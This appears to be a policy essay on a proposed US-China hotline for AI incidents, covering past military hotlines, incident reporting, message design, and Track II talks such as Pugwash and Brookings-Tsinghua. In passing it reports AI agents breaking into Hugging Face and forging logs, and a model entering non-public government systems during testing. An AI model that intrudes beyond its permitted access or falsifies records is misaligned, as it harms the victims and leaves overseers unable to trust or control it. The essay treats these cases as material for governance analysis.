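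The two governments could keep a general phrase and agree on examples of what it covers. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese side ask questions. Officials from both sides could then say whether and when they would have expected a warning about it. Any disagreement would come up while they were discussing a past attack rather than during a new one.

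## Would a hotline for AI incidents work?

Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in several past crises, so the new channel for AI incidents could fail even if the equipment works. The two governments also have to decide who will send an alert, what it should contain and what each side should do next. By early December 2026 they had not published any answers.

### The record since 1998

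In January 1998 the US and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, it set no rules for ships. The two governments also set up a direct line between their leaders that year. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, calls on this line went unanswered, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

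On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where Chinese authorities held its 24 crew members for eleven days. American officials tried repeatedly to reach Chinese leaders and got no response. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said that in very difficult situations it was "sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone".

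The American and Chinese armed forces added a Defence Telephone Link in 2008, but users have to request a call 48 hours ahead, as Elmgren and Koh point out. In November 2014 the two countries agreed on legally non-binding rules for encounters between their ships, which they extended to aircraft a year later. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole decade before. China blamed the American flights.

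In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling talks between senior commanders, annual talks on defence policy and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It never formally suspended the telephone link, but Elmgren and Koh judge that the cancellations made it effectively unusable. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China's defence ministry declined, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

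Military talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers held the latest MMCA meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, and reviewed how the 2014 rules had worked that year. The arrangement has lasted 28 years, but China has suspended it when relations were at their worst.

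In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) cites a call that seems to have eased tension between the two countries. In October 2020 American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack around the US election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack were coming. Ruhl also warns that the evidence on hotlines is thin, because governments keep most crisis messages secret and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the hotline. The public record may make hotlines look less useful than they are, since calls that help may stay classified for decades while unanswered ones make news.

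### Why the calls go unanswered

Ruhl attributes the failures mainly to a lack of shared habit. Washington and Moscow learned from the Cuban Missile Crisis to use their hotline, but Washington and Beijing have never built a similar shared culture. If Ruhl is right, more practice would help. Specialists on China often add that a Chinese officer can't speak for the government without instructions, and that senior leaders may need many hours to agree on them.

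Chinese officials want American ships and aircraft to stay away from China's coast, as Defence Minister Li Shangfu told a conference in Singapore in June 2023. They object that a crisis channel makes it safer to continue close patrols. Some Chinese experts compare setting up such a channel to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

The argument is logically sound. If a channel halved the chance of an encounter ending badly and the United States then doubled its patrols, the overall danger would not change. But there is little evidence that American commanders plan patrols around the quality of the telephone link, and they patrolled regularly while the channels were closed.

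The objection that a hotline gives cover for the other side's behaviour is weaker for AI, because a laboratory in either country could cause an accident, so neither government could claim that the hotline covers only the other. Beijing could still complain that alerts let American companies release risky models and apologise afterwards.

### Machines without crews

Some AI incidents will resemble earlier incidents at sea. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the ship operating it was nearby. China returned the drone five days later. No one was hurt, but if the drone had been armed or had steered towards the Chinese ship, the Chinese crew would have had to guess whether anyone had ordered what it was doing.

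Horowitz and Scharre's proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement is meant for such encounters. Like the 1972 agreement, it would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other forces. It would also try to clarify how far a machine's actions were intended by a human. A commission on AI and national security created by Congress made the same suggestion. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing US-China competition.

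Suppose the rules required a drone to keep a fixed distance from warships and to broadcast a signal if it lost contact with its operators. Engineers could write both requirements into its software, and the drone might follow them more reliably than a young captain would. But if a software update contained an error, every drone in a fleet might break the rule on the same day, which would look much more like an attack than a single captain breaking it. The agreement would also leave open whether the drone had any right to be there, the question that most undermined the 2014 rules.

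In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose leaving military AI in the physical world to the MMCA and the other defence channels. For everything else, they propose a standing dialogue modelled on the MMCA, in which officials, technical experts and company representatives would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write alert procedures and review each incident afterwards. They chose this model because regular meetings on a narrow subject have proved sustainable. But Beijing cancelled the MMCA meetings in 2022, and Elmgren and Koh recommend that civilian agencies host an alert channel because political shocks easily disrupt military contacts.

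### From a laboratory to a government

In New York on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which the US and China could promptly alert each other to serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Before Washington can send an alert, someone has to notice the incident and report it to the government.

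Governments that use nuclear channels usually know the facts they have to report, as when they plan to launch a missile. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have exchanged such notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers since 1987. But private companies hold the facts about AI incidents. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) points out that some of the year's break-ins by AI models became known only months later, and some only because the companies reported themselves. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reported that this happened during an internal training and testing exercise, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

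Developers of open-weight models may never notice an incident, because other people run the copies on their own machines. Sometimes the evidence is in another country. Bessent said that a Chinese model called Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In a case like that, an American company might learn of a Chinese problem before Beijing did.

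The next delay comes between the company and the government. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's trained parameters, and New York's law gives them about 72 hours to report, according to GCSP. Those reports go to state officials, who are not part of the channel to Beijing. The federal government still depends largely on what companies choose to tell it. Bessent told Axios that people at the laboratories "have to accept responsibility", although the administration reserved the right to step in.

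Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 set a shorter deadline, giving operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. But the rules mainly cover attacks on an operator's own network, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report a model that had attacked someone else's network.

These deadlines are far too long for the worst cases. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). A company that used its full 72 hours would report long after that decision.

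*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a federal system to close this gap, modelled on American rules for civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, developers would have to make a case that it was safe for national security. After release, they would have to notify a government agency of any incident, and the agency would help revise their safety procedures. Congress has passed nothing like it. Al-Sayed concludes that a nuclear-style channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. That is a little too strong, because a company in serious trouble may well tell the government voluntarily, and the armed forces know about their own accidents. But for now the American end of the channel depends on companies choosing to report their incidents.

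### Experts without authority, officials without expertise

Officials who receive a report must decide whether it deserves an alert. The September agreement does not define an incident, and after the Shenzhen meeting Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes summarised his argument shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, and nothing published since has answered it.

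Elmgren and Koh offer a definition of an AI incident that officials could use: a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, and which endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model's gradual decline in quality, would not count. They would handle clearly hostile acts by the other government through different channels. That exclusion is awkward because officials often won't know at first whether an act was hostile, and finding out is the main reason to call.

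It also isn't clear who would make the judgement. Asia Society calls the split between technical skill and political power in both governments an "expertise-authority gap", and the main candidates on each side illustrate it:

| Body | What it would bring | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US)** | The government's best model testers and close contact with developers | Power to order anything |
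| **National Security Agency (US)** | Technical skill and great influence in Washington | Suitability as a counterpart, because it spies on China |
| **Office of the National Cyber Director (US)** | Coordination of cyber policy across agencies | A mandate beyond cybersecurity |
| **Treasury (US)** | Bessent's access to Trump | Staff and experience in AI |
| **State Department (US)** | Experience of running the American nuclear centre | Its own model testers |
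| **Cyberspace Administration (China)** | Regulatory power over AI and closeness to senior leaders | Clear authority over frontier risks |
| **Foreign Ministry (China)** | Diplomatic experience and the lead in earlier talks | Technical expertise |

Politics makes the American position less stable than it looks in the table. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the testing center's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. A Chinese official looking for a permanent counterpart there would have had to start again within a week.

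Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the bodies, with the State Department running the American end with support from the testing center, and the Foreign Ministry running the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want the wider talks to combine senior officials with technical experts. They blame the failure in Geneva in 2024 on a mismatch between the two delegations. Asia Society is harder on the American side, arguing that the Geneva channel collapsed after the change of president because generalists staffed it in both countries.

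Pairing would put the right people in touch, but it adds a handover. A tester might understand an incident within an hour, then spend several more hours persuading an official who can approve a message to Beijing. Governments could avoid this delay by allowing a duty officer to send a brief first notice without approval and leaving the fuller account to senior officials. That would require political leaders to give up some control over what their rival hears, and neither government has said it would do this.

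### The message and the reply

The officer who receives an alert must be sure it came from the other government. Criminals can imitate a minister's voice with AI, and an AI system that forges logs might also forge an alert. Engineers normally solve this with a digital signature, which the sender creates with a secret key and the receiver checks with a matching public key. A valid signature proves who sent the message but not that its contents are true. Washington and Beijing have not said what technology they will use, and they may start with telephone calls between officials who know each other.

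The nuclear centres exchange short messages in a fixed format. Al-Sayed thinks agreeing on a format for AI would force both governments to work through technical and organisational questions they have avoided. A useful form might state what the system did, when it started, which networks it reached, whether it was still active and what the sender was doing to stop it. Elmgren and Koh would restrict the channel to such technical facts and leave out blame and secret intelligence. They suggest adapting existing templates, such as the one the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wrote for AI incidents.

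Even plain technical facts can be sensitive. A victim can remove an intruder faster if it knows which flaw the intruder used, but it could also use that information to attack other networks with the same flaw. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. This is realistic, though an alert with less information is less useful to the receiver.

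Getting a reply may be the step most likely to fail, given the record since 1999. It would help if a Chinese duty officer could confirm within minutes that a message had arrived, without waiting for leaders to decide what they thought of it. Elmgren and Koh also want the two sides to use the channel regularly for routine exchanges, so that staff know the procedure before an emergency. Practice cannot entirely solve the problem, because China's silence in 2022 and 2023 was deliberate. An AI accident during a crisis over Taiwan would come when the risk of misreading was highest and when Beijing was most likely to have stopped talking.

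### What each side would hold back from

An alert is useful only if it changes what the other side does. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification, and classifies it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Neither government has promised to refrain from anything after an alert. They could agree that the sender would shut down the system, keep its records and not use any access it had gained. The receiver would postpone retaliation for a few hours but remain free to defend its networks.

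An attacker could exploit a long pause by announcing an "accident" to gain time, but having no pause is more dangerous in some cases. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 American nuclear policy leaves open a nuclear response to some extremely damaging non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, the experts who issued the September warning proposed a hotline along with stronger rules that would put nuclear systems off limits and require human control over any cyberattack with serious consequences. If both governments kept such rules, an official who found an AI agent in a nuclear network would have more reason to suspect an accident.

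A hotline also affects how officials interpret silence. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Washington to warn them after 90 per cent of accidents, and to send a false warning as cover for 30 per cent of attacks. A warning would then raise the chance that this is an accident from 50 to 75 per cent, while silence would lower it to 12.5 per cent.

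If American companies detect and report only half of their accidents, Washington can warn Beijing about only 45 per cent of them. When no warning comes, Beijing should still put the chance of an accident at 44 per cent. Chinese officials who believed that Washington knew everything American laboratories were doing would be far too quick to conclude that they were under attack. A hotline could therefore make an undetected accident more dangerous, unless each side admits how little it may know about its own laboratories.

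### If the victim of the July attack had been Chinese

Suppose the OpenAI-based agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had entered a large Chinese cloud company instead.

The Chinese company might well have noticed first, while Washington knew nothing. A hotline that carried only warnings from the country whose model was responsible would have been useless at that point, so both sides must also be able to use it to ask questions. Chinese officials would have asked whether the agents were American and whether anyone had ordered the attack. American officials would have had to ask OpenAI. The logs that the agents forged might have misled OpenAI's staff, so the officials would have been wise to call their first answer provisional. They would also have had to check with US intelligence agencies, because the people staffing the hotline might not have known about a secret operation.

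A denial would not have persuaded Beijing, since Washington would also have denied a real operation. Stopping the agents at an announced time would have shown that Americans could control them, but a spy agency could have done that too. Handing over a full list of the machines the agents had entered, including any that Chinese engineers had missed, would have been more convincing. A spy agency would be reluctant to give up hidden access, so the list would have been a costly signal in Kydd's sense. It would not have been conclusive, because an agency might sacrifice some access to protect the rest.

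The list would also have helped the company clean its networks. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team used an open model from China because safeguards in closed American models had blocked it from using them for defence (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A Chinese company could have used the same model, but only OpenAI had the records of what its agents had been doing.

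In the meantime, Chinese security services might have broken into the American servers running the agents, only to stop them. Americans who did not know the reason could have taken this for an unprovoked attack. If Washington had agreed to shut the agents down within a few hours and Beijing had agreed to wait that long, each promise would have prevented the other side's most likely mistake. The channel is best suited to this kind of event, because both governments would want it to end and neither would lose much by sharing the facts. The company would lose more, since its records could be used against it in court.

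### When a warning gives away a secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record, a cybersecurity news service, reported that the United States had briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery. There is no public record of a similar warning to Beijing.

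The AI channel might not cover such a case. The discovery falls outside Elmgren and Koh's definition because no model had malfunctioned and nobody had been attacked. Bessent's phrase, serious incidents involving a country's models, could be read to include or exclude it.

A government that warns a rival about a weak code gives up a source of intelligence, which it would not do by warning about runaway agents. If it knows how to break the code, it can read messages that others believe are secure, but a rival that learns of the weakness will replace the code. Even if the warning named only the algorithm and not the method of breaking it, Chinese researchers would know where to look, and they could then use the weakness against countries that had not yet changed their systems, including the United States.

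The United States also has good reasons to warn China. If criminals used the weakness against Chinese banks, the damage would spread through world trade. Chinese commanders who suspected that Washington could read or forge their orders might fear losing control of their forces in a crisis and feel pressure to act early. The secret may not last anyway. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a Chinese laboratory could probably do the same. If the chance of that were 10 per cent a month, the secret would have only a 53 per cent chance of lasting six months.

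American officials already make a similar choice about ordinary software. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies weigh whether to tell a company about a flaw so it can be repaired or keep the flaw secret for spying. The NSA runs the secretariat. Any warning to China about cryptography would probably need a similar review, which could take much longer than a hotline is meant to allow.

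The public announcement was a partial warning. The companies said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected, so Chinese engineers learned what kind of standard to move to but not how to exploit the weakness. For discoveries like this, a public statement may work better than a private channel, because it reaches every country at once and shows no favour to a rival. Washington and Beijing could agree that such discoveries do not belong in the channel. Then neither would have to treat the other's silence about such a discovery as a broken promise, and both could keep the channel for accidents already under way.

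## What can unofficial talks and secret channels add?

During an AI incident, officials will have little time to work out what the other government means by its terms. Experts outside government can do that years earlier in private Track II talks, where they speak for no government. Leaders can also send envoys to speak for them through a secret back channel, often without other officials' knowledge. These envoys can sometimes settle issues that public negotiators can't.

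Track II talks are useful for testing ideas because the participants have no authority. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in unofficial US-China talks on AI, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over the results. They can adopt an idea, or ignore it and say they never heard it. Serving officials rarely have time for what Edelman calls "100-hour dialogues", but experts who meet for years learn how the other side uses words and get to know people they can call later.

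A back channel lets a leader make a concession privately. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. The next day, Khrushchev announced that he would remove his missiles from Cuba. Most Americans did not learn of the promise for many years and concluded that President Kennedy had won by standing firm. A secret concession can end a crisis, but it is a poor precedent because later leaders may not know about it.

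### Pugwash and two treaties

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first such conference, which took place in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy together.

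In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests. They hoped these would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet soil. The idea had reached both leaders within months, but it did not settle the dispute over inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

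Other claims about Pugwash's influence rest on the memories of people with an interest in its success. The *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* reports that people closely involved in negotiating the test ban and the ABM Treaty gave the conferences direct credit. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, listed six agreements that he thought came from Pugwash proposals, according to a document quoted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. The list includes the Biological Weapons Convention and SALT I as well as the test ban. It covers so many of the period's main agreements that it doesn't help much to show which ones Pugwash influenced and which it merely discussed.

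The physicist Frank von Hippel also counts the test ban among scientists' successes, but he adds in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025) that politicians are more likely to listen when the public is engaged. In 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT and dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing crew. By 1963 leaders had heard years of public protest about fallout, which is a rival explanation for the treaty that moved tests underground.

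Researchers have examined the ABM Treaty more closely. American scientists thought that missile defences would speed up the arms race and also tempt a country to strike first, because its defences would then only have to stop a weakened retaliation. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists learned this reasoning through Pugwash and persuaded their leaders of it. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* tests each step of his argument.

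The best evidence for the value of unofficial talks is that some participants changed their minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case. Later that year, after more informal meetings, two American scientists found him more sympathetic. The Americans had arrived with an argument and repeated it to people who had begun to trust them. Supporters of Track II talks often hope that participants will develop a new policy together, but these scientists did not.

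It is harder to show that these scientists changed Soviet policy. They had access to the leadership, and officials followed the meetings closely enough to notice when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed at a 1967 conference. But Rani finds very little evidence of what the scientists told the leaders. The leaders could also have heard the argument from American officials. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, made it to Kosygin in person in June 1967, and Kosygin rejected it.

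By the time of the SALT talks, Soviet leaders wanted an agreement with Washington. They may also have decided that their missile defences would never work, in which case they gave up little. Rani thinks it is about equally likely that they still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists' argument to give it up. In either case, the scientists succeeded when their leaders already had other reasons to agree.

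Recent historians are cautious too. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on Pugwash, write of its "modest impact on world politics". Kraft (2018) thinks it arguably shaped the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly. Pugwash was at least cheap to run. The American branch estimated it needed $50,000 for 1963, roughly half a million dollars today, and in most years it had to manage on about half of that.

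### The Kissinger-Dobrynin channel

In February 1969 President Richard Nixon told Dobrynin that he wanted a private line to the Soviet leaders. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ran it from the White House without the State Department's knowledge. Three years later Kissinger was briefing Dobrynin on what the American secretary of state did and did not know about relations with Moscow, according to Soviet records described by the National Security Archive (2007).

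The channel did break a deadlock in the SALT talks. By 1970 the delegations could not agree on which offensive weapons to count. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger used the channel to suggest a separate agreement on missile defences together with a freeze on new land-based missiles, and the two governments announced a deal along these lines on 20 May.

Secrecy nearly wrecked the agreement eleven days before it was announced. On a boat trip near Vienna, the head of the Soviet delegation, Vladimir Semenov, talked for five hours with his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, and outlined terms very close to Kissinger's. "Smith never heard of it," Kissinger complained to Dobrynin by telephone, according to a transcript in the Office of the Historian's *155. Editorial Note*. Kissinger could not tell Smith that the proposal had started in the White House, and he feared having to reply formally to what was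 really an American offer. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority and that the Soviet delegation knew nothing of the private talks. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, concludes in Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012) that Soviet negotiators did know and sometimes used the knowledge to seek better terms.

The more serious error concerned missiles on submarines. The Office of the Historian's *124. Memorandum of Conversation* is Kissinger's record of an offer to Dobrynin to freeze land-based missiles and leave submarines for later. Dobrynin could consult experts at the Soviet foreign ministry who knew about the talks, but Kissinger would not consult experts at the State Department. Dobrynin noticed that Kissinger avoided details for fear of being "caught flat-footed".

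The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the submarine missiles included, so Kissinger had to reopen the question. In February 1972 Dobrynin objected that a freeze might stop a Soviet programme already under way while the United States prepared a new one. The two sides settled the matter in Moscow that May, hours before the signing, while American SALT negotiators waited in Helsinki. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on submarines and the United States 710. Critics in Congress attacked the unequal totals, and the Senate asked that any future treaty set equal limits.

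Better staff work might not have lowered the Soviet numbers, because the Soviet Union was building submarines quickly and the United States was not. But it would probably have exposed the problem a year earlier, when American negotiators had more time to bargain. Smith also complained about "how loose the drafting was" in the White House texts, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*.

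Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, rejects the charge that he worked without experts. He estimates that the official process handled at least 90 per cent of the SALT negotiations, and says the secret channel was used only when the negotiators or the American agencies were stuck. A panel on verification met more than fifty times in Nixon's first term. Kissinger also noticed that the channel worked best while the departments did not know about it. Once they knew, they took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions. But experts who prepare options do not necessarily check an offer before it goes out, and Kissinger handled the negotiations on submarines himself.

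Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, told the National Security Archive that the channel had produced a new basis for agreement. He had no doubt that the delegations could have found a similar one if Nixon had let them explore the same ideas. Nobody can test that, but it is a fair objection, since the White House had denied its negotiators the flexibility that made the channel productive. Kissinger himself calls the arrangement "not a precedent for the future".

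The AI talks of 2026 carry a similar risk. A small group around Bessent led them for the United States, and the Shenzhen pledge on military decisions came out of a private conversation between leaders, with no published text. A weapons specialist in the room might have asked at once whether the pledge covered warships' automatic guns. Even the detailed records that Kissinger and Dobrynin each kept sometimes differed. In September 1970 Kissinger recorded that he had warned of a "turning point" in relations, but the phrase does not appear in Dobrynin's report to Moscow.

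### From the Brookings-Tsinghua talks to Lima

The strongest case for Track II diplomacy on AI is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS. The idea came up at a forum in Beijing in July 2019, and the first round followed that October. The early leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. According to the South China Morning Post, the first three rounds dealt with AI-enabled military systems, including which targets and data should be off-limits to them. Two private foundations paid for the talks, and the teams usually met in neutral countries.

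Participants in the dialogue described their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years, so nobody had to worry about how their words would look at home. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were especially valuable. The memos gave each team evidence that the other understood the dangers. A side that believes the other doesn't understand them and will rush ahead has a reason to cut corners too.

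The teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of them around accidents that could have happened to either country, so that nobody had to defend their own side. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Each side also proposed its own scenarios, and the differences between them showed what each feared most.

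Participants say that this work led to the Lima statement on nuclear use. Colin Kahl, who led the American team at the time, said that the talks had revealed agreement on human control of nuclear launches and that Biden and Xi then endorsed the principle. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and says that five years of these discussions laid the groundwork. For this to be true, an idea had to pass from the meeting room to officials and then change what a government was willing to say. The evidence is thinner at each step, as it is for Pugwash:

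| Step | Pugwash and the ABM Treaty | Brookings-Tsinghua and Lima |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts come to agree** | Americans who met the Soviet delegation's head saw a change | Both teams say they agreed |
| **They tell officials** | They had access, but few records survive | They had contacts, but no record is public |
| **Officials change policy as a result** | Disputed | Unlikely in Washington, unknown in Beijing |
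| **Leaders commit** | Binding treaty, 1972 | Short statement, 2024 |

The second step is easy to believe, since Kahl had run policy at the Pentagon until 2023 and Fu Ying had spent decades in the Chinese foreign service. The claim is weakest at the third step. Washington had adopted the principle in 2022, so the talks can't have persuaded it in 2024. By November 2023 the White House already wanted to discuss AI in nuclear command with China, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). One expert quoted there thought that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

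The talks could therefore have made a difference mainly in Beijing, whose records are not public. China declined to endorse similar language in Seoul in September 2024 and accepted it in Lima two months later. Five years of expert meetings can't explain why Beijing changed its position in those two months. It may have disliked other parts of the Seoul text, or wanted a result from Xi's last meeting with Biden. The talks may still have made acceptance easier by giving Chinese officials an idea that their own experts had already examined. That is a useful contribution, though smaller than the one Brookings claims.

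The teams have since produced ideas that go beyond Lima. In a response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl proposed that the two countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Kahl also suggested that a human should have to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters between their ships or aircraft. This is narrower and much clearer than the pledge Bessent described after Shenzhen, and negotiators who want to put that pledge in writing could start there.

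### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closer to the original Pugwash, because most participants are scientists and they publish what they agree on. Participants met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist.

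At the Beijing meeting they signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It says that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
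- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

In Venice they added that developers must show their own governments that their systems will not cross such lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards.

It is hard to find evidence that governments have taken up ideas from unofficial talks. China's AI safety framework of September 2025 came out two months after the Shanghai meeting and discusses loss of control, but the 2024 version had already raised that danger. Campaigners asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but Washington and Beijing instead backed the Carolina Principles against AI-specific rules. Brookings reported that in the consultations before the UN's July dialogue, governments were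 the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

The July attack on Hugging Face came close to the lines on cyberattacks and deception, but there is no public sign that either government judged it by them. The scientists have shown that prominent Chinese and Western researchers can sign the same specific text, which their governments have rarely done. But the Pugwash scientists also had leaders who wanted an agreement, and neither Trump nor Xi has shown interest in this one.

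### Company to company

The quickest warning about a frontier model might pass directly between companies. American officials planned to propose at the September talks that laboratories share information on threats, but neither government listed such an arrangement among the summit's results.

American companies can already do this among themselves through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Meserole now runs. The forum helps its members exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. A version that included Chinese companies might begin by sharing information about criminals who move from one company's model to another's. If a laboratory in Shanghai found a group using its model to plan break-ins, it could describe the group's methods to a laboratory in San Francisco without revealing how its own model works.

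Chinese law makes this harder. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days and barred people from giving undisclosed flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. An American laboratory that shared an unrepaired flaw would have to assume that Chinese intelligence might see it. American policy is also an obstacle. In May 2024 the Chinese company Zhipu signed a set of safety commitments in Seoul alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight months later the US government put Zhipu on its export blacklist, and lawyers at an American company would now be cautious about approving technical contact.

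The companies also accuse one another of theft. A company that suspects a rival of training on its model's answers won't readily explain how it detects suspicious accounts, because the rival could then evade detection. Reports about criminals and terrorists are therefore a more realistic start than reports about the companies' own failures. Those failures most need a warning, and the government channel still matters for them.

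### Are the talks worth having?

Sceptics say Chinese experts cannot speak independently, so Americans learn only the official line. Soviet scientists worked under similar control. Moscow tried to direct its Pugwash delegates, and one was a KGB agent. Yet Evangelista thinks this agent may have reported the discussions directly to the leadership. Close ties to the state make a participant a less reliable source of private opinion but a more useful messenger. Before a negotiation, Americans can treat what a Chinese expert says as evidence of what Beijing will tolerate.

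Chinese participants' lack of independence can still mislead Americans who forget it. In the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, the Chinese side was more doubtful than the American side that AI would soon match human abilities in general. Dong Ting of Tsinghua attributed this to differences in philosophy and a Chinese focus on practical uses. The doubt could be sincere, or it could be convenient to express while Chinese laboratories try to catch up, and Americans can't tell which from the talks alone. American participants are not wholly independent either, and many hope to return to government.

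The fear that talks will leak technology is reasonable for some subjects. Kahl acknowledges that the openness needed to build confidence can create security weaknesses, and he worries about espionage. He proposes exchanging the principles and procedures for testing military AI but "not code". Even procedures reveal something, since a list of tests shows which failures a country worries about. Still, the known risk from discussing imagined crises and exchanging memos on common failures is small compared with the risk from hacking. Some talks are also meant to transfer ideas, as when American scientists wanted Soviet scientists to take home the argument against missile defences.

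The complaint that the talks substitute for action is harder to answer. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams have kept meeting while both armed forces added AI to their weapons. Edelman says that nobody wants "a conversation for its own sake", but a private dialogue that has friendly funders can continue for years without having to show results. There is little evidence, though, that the dialogue has displaced official work. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China centre, calls the official round in Geneva "shambolic". More unofficial preparation might have helped, if officials had used it.

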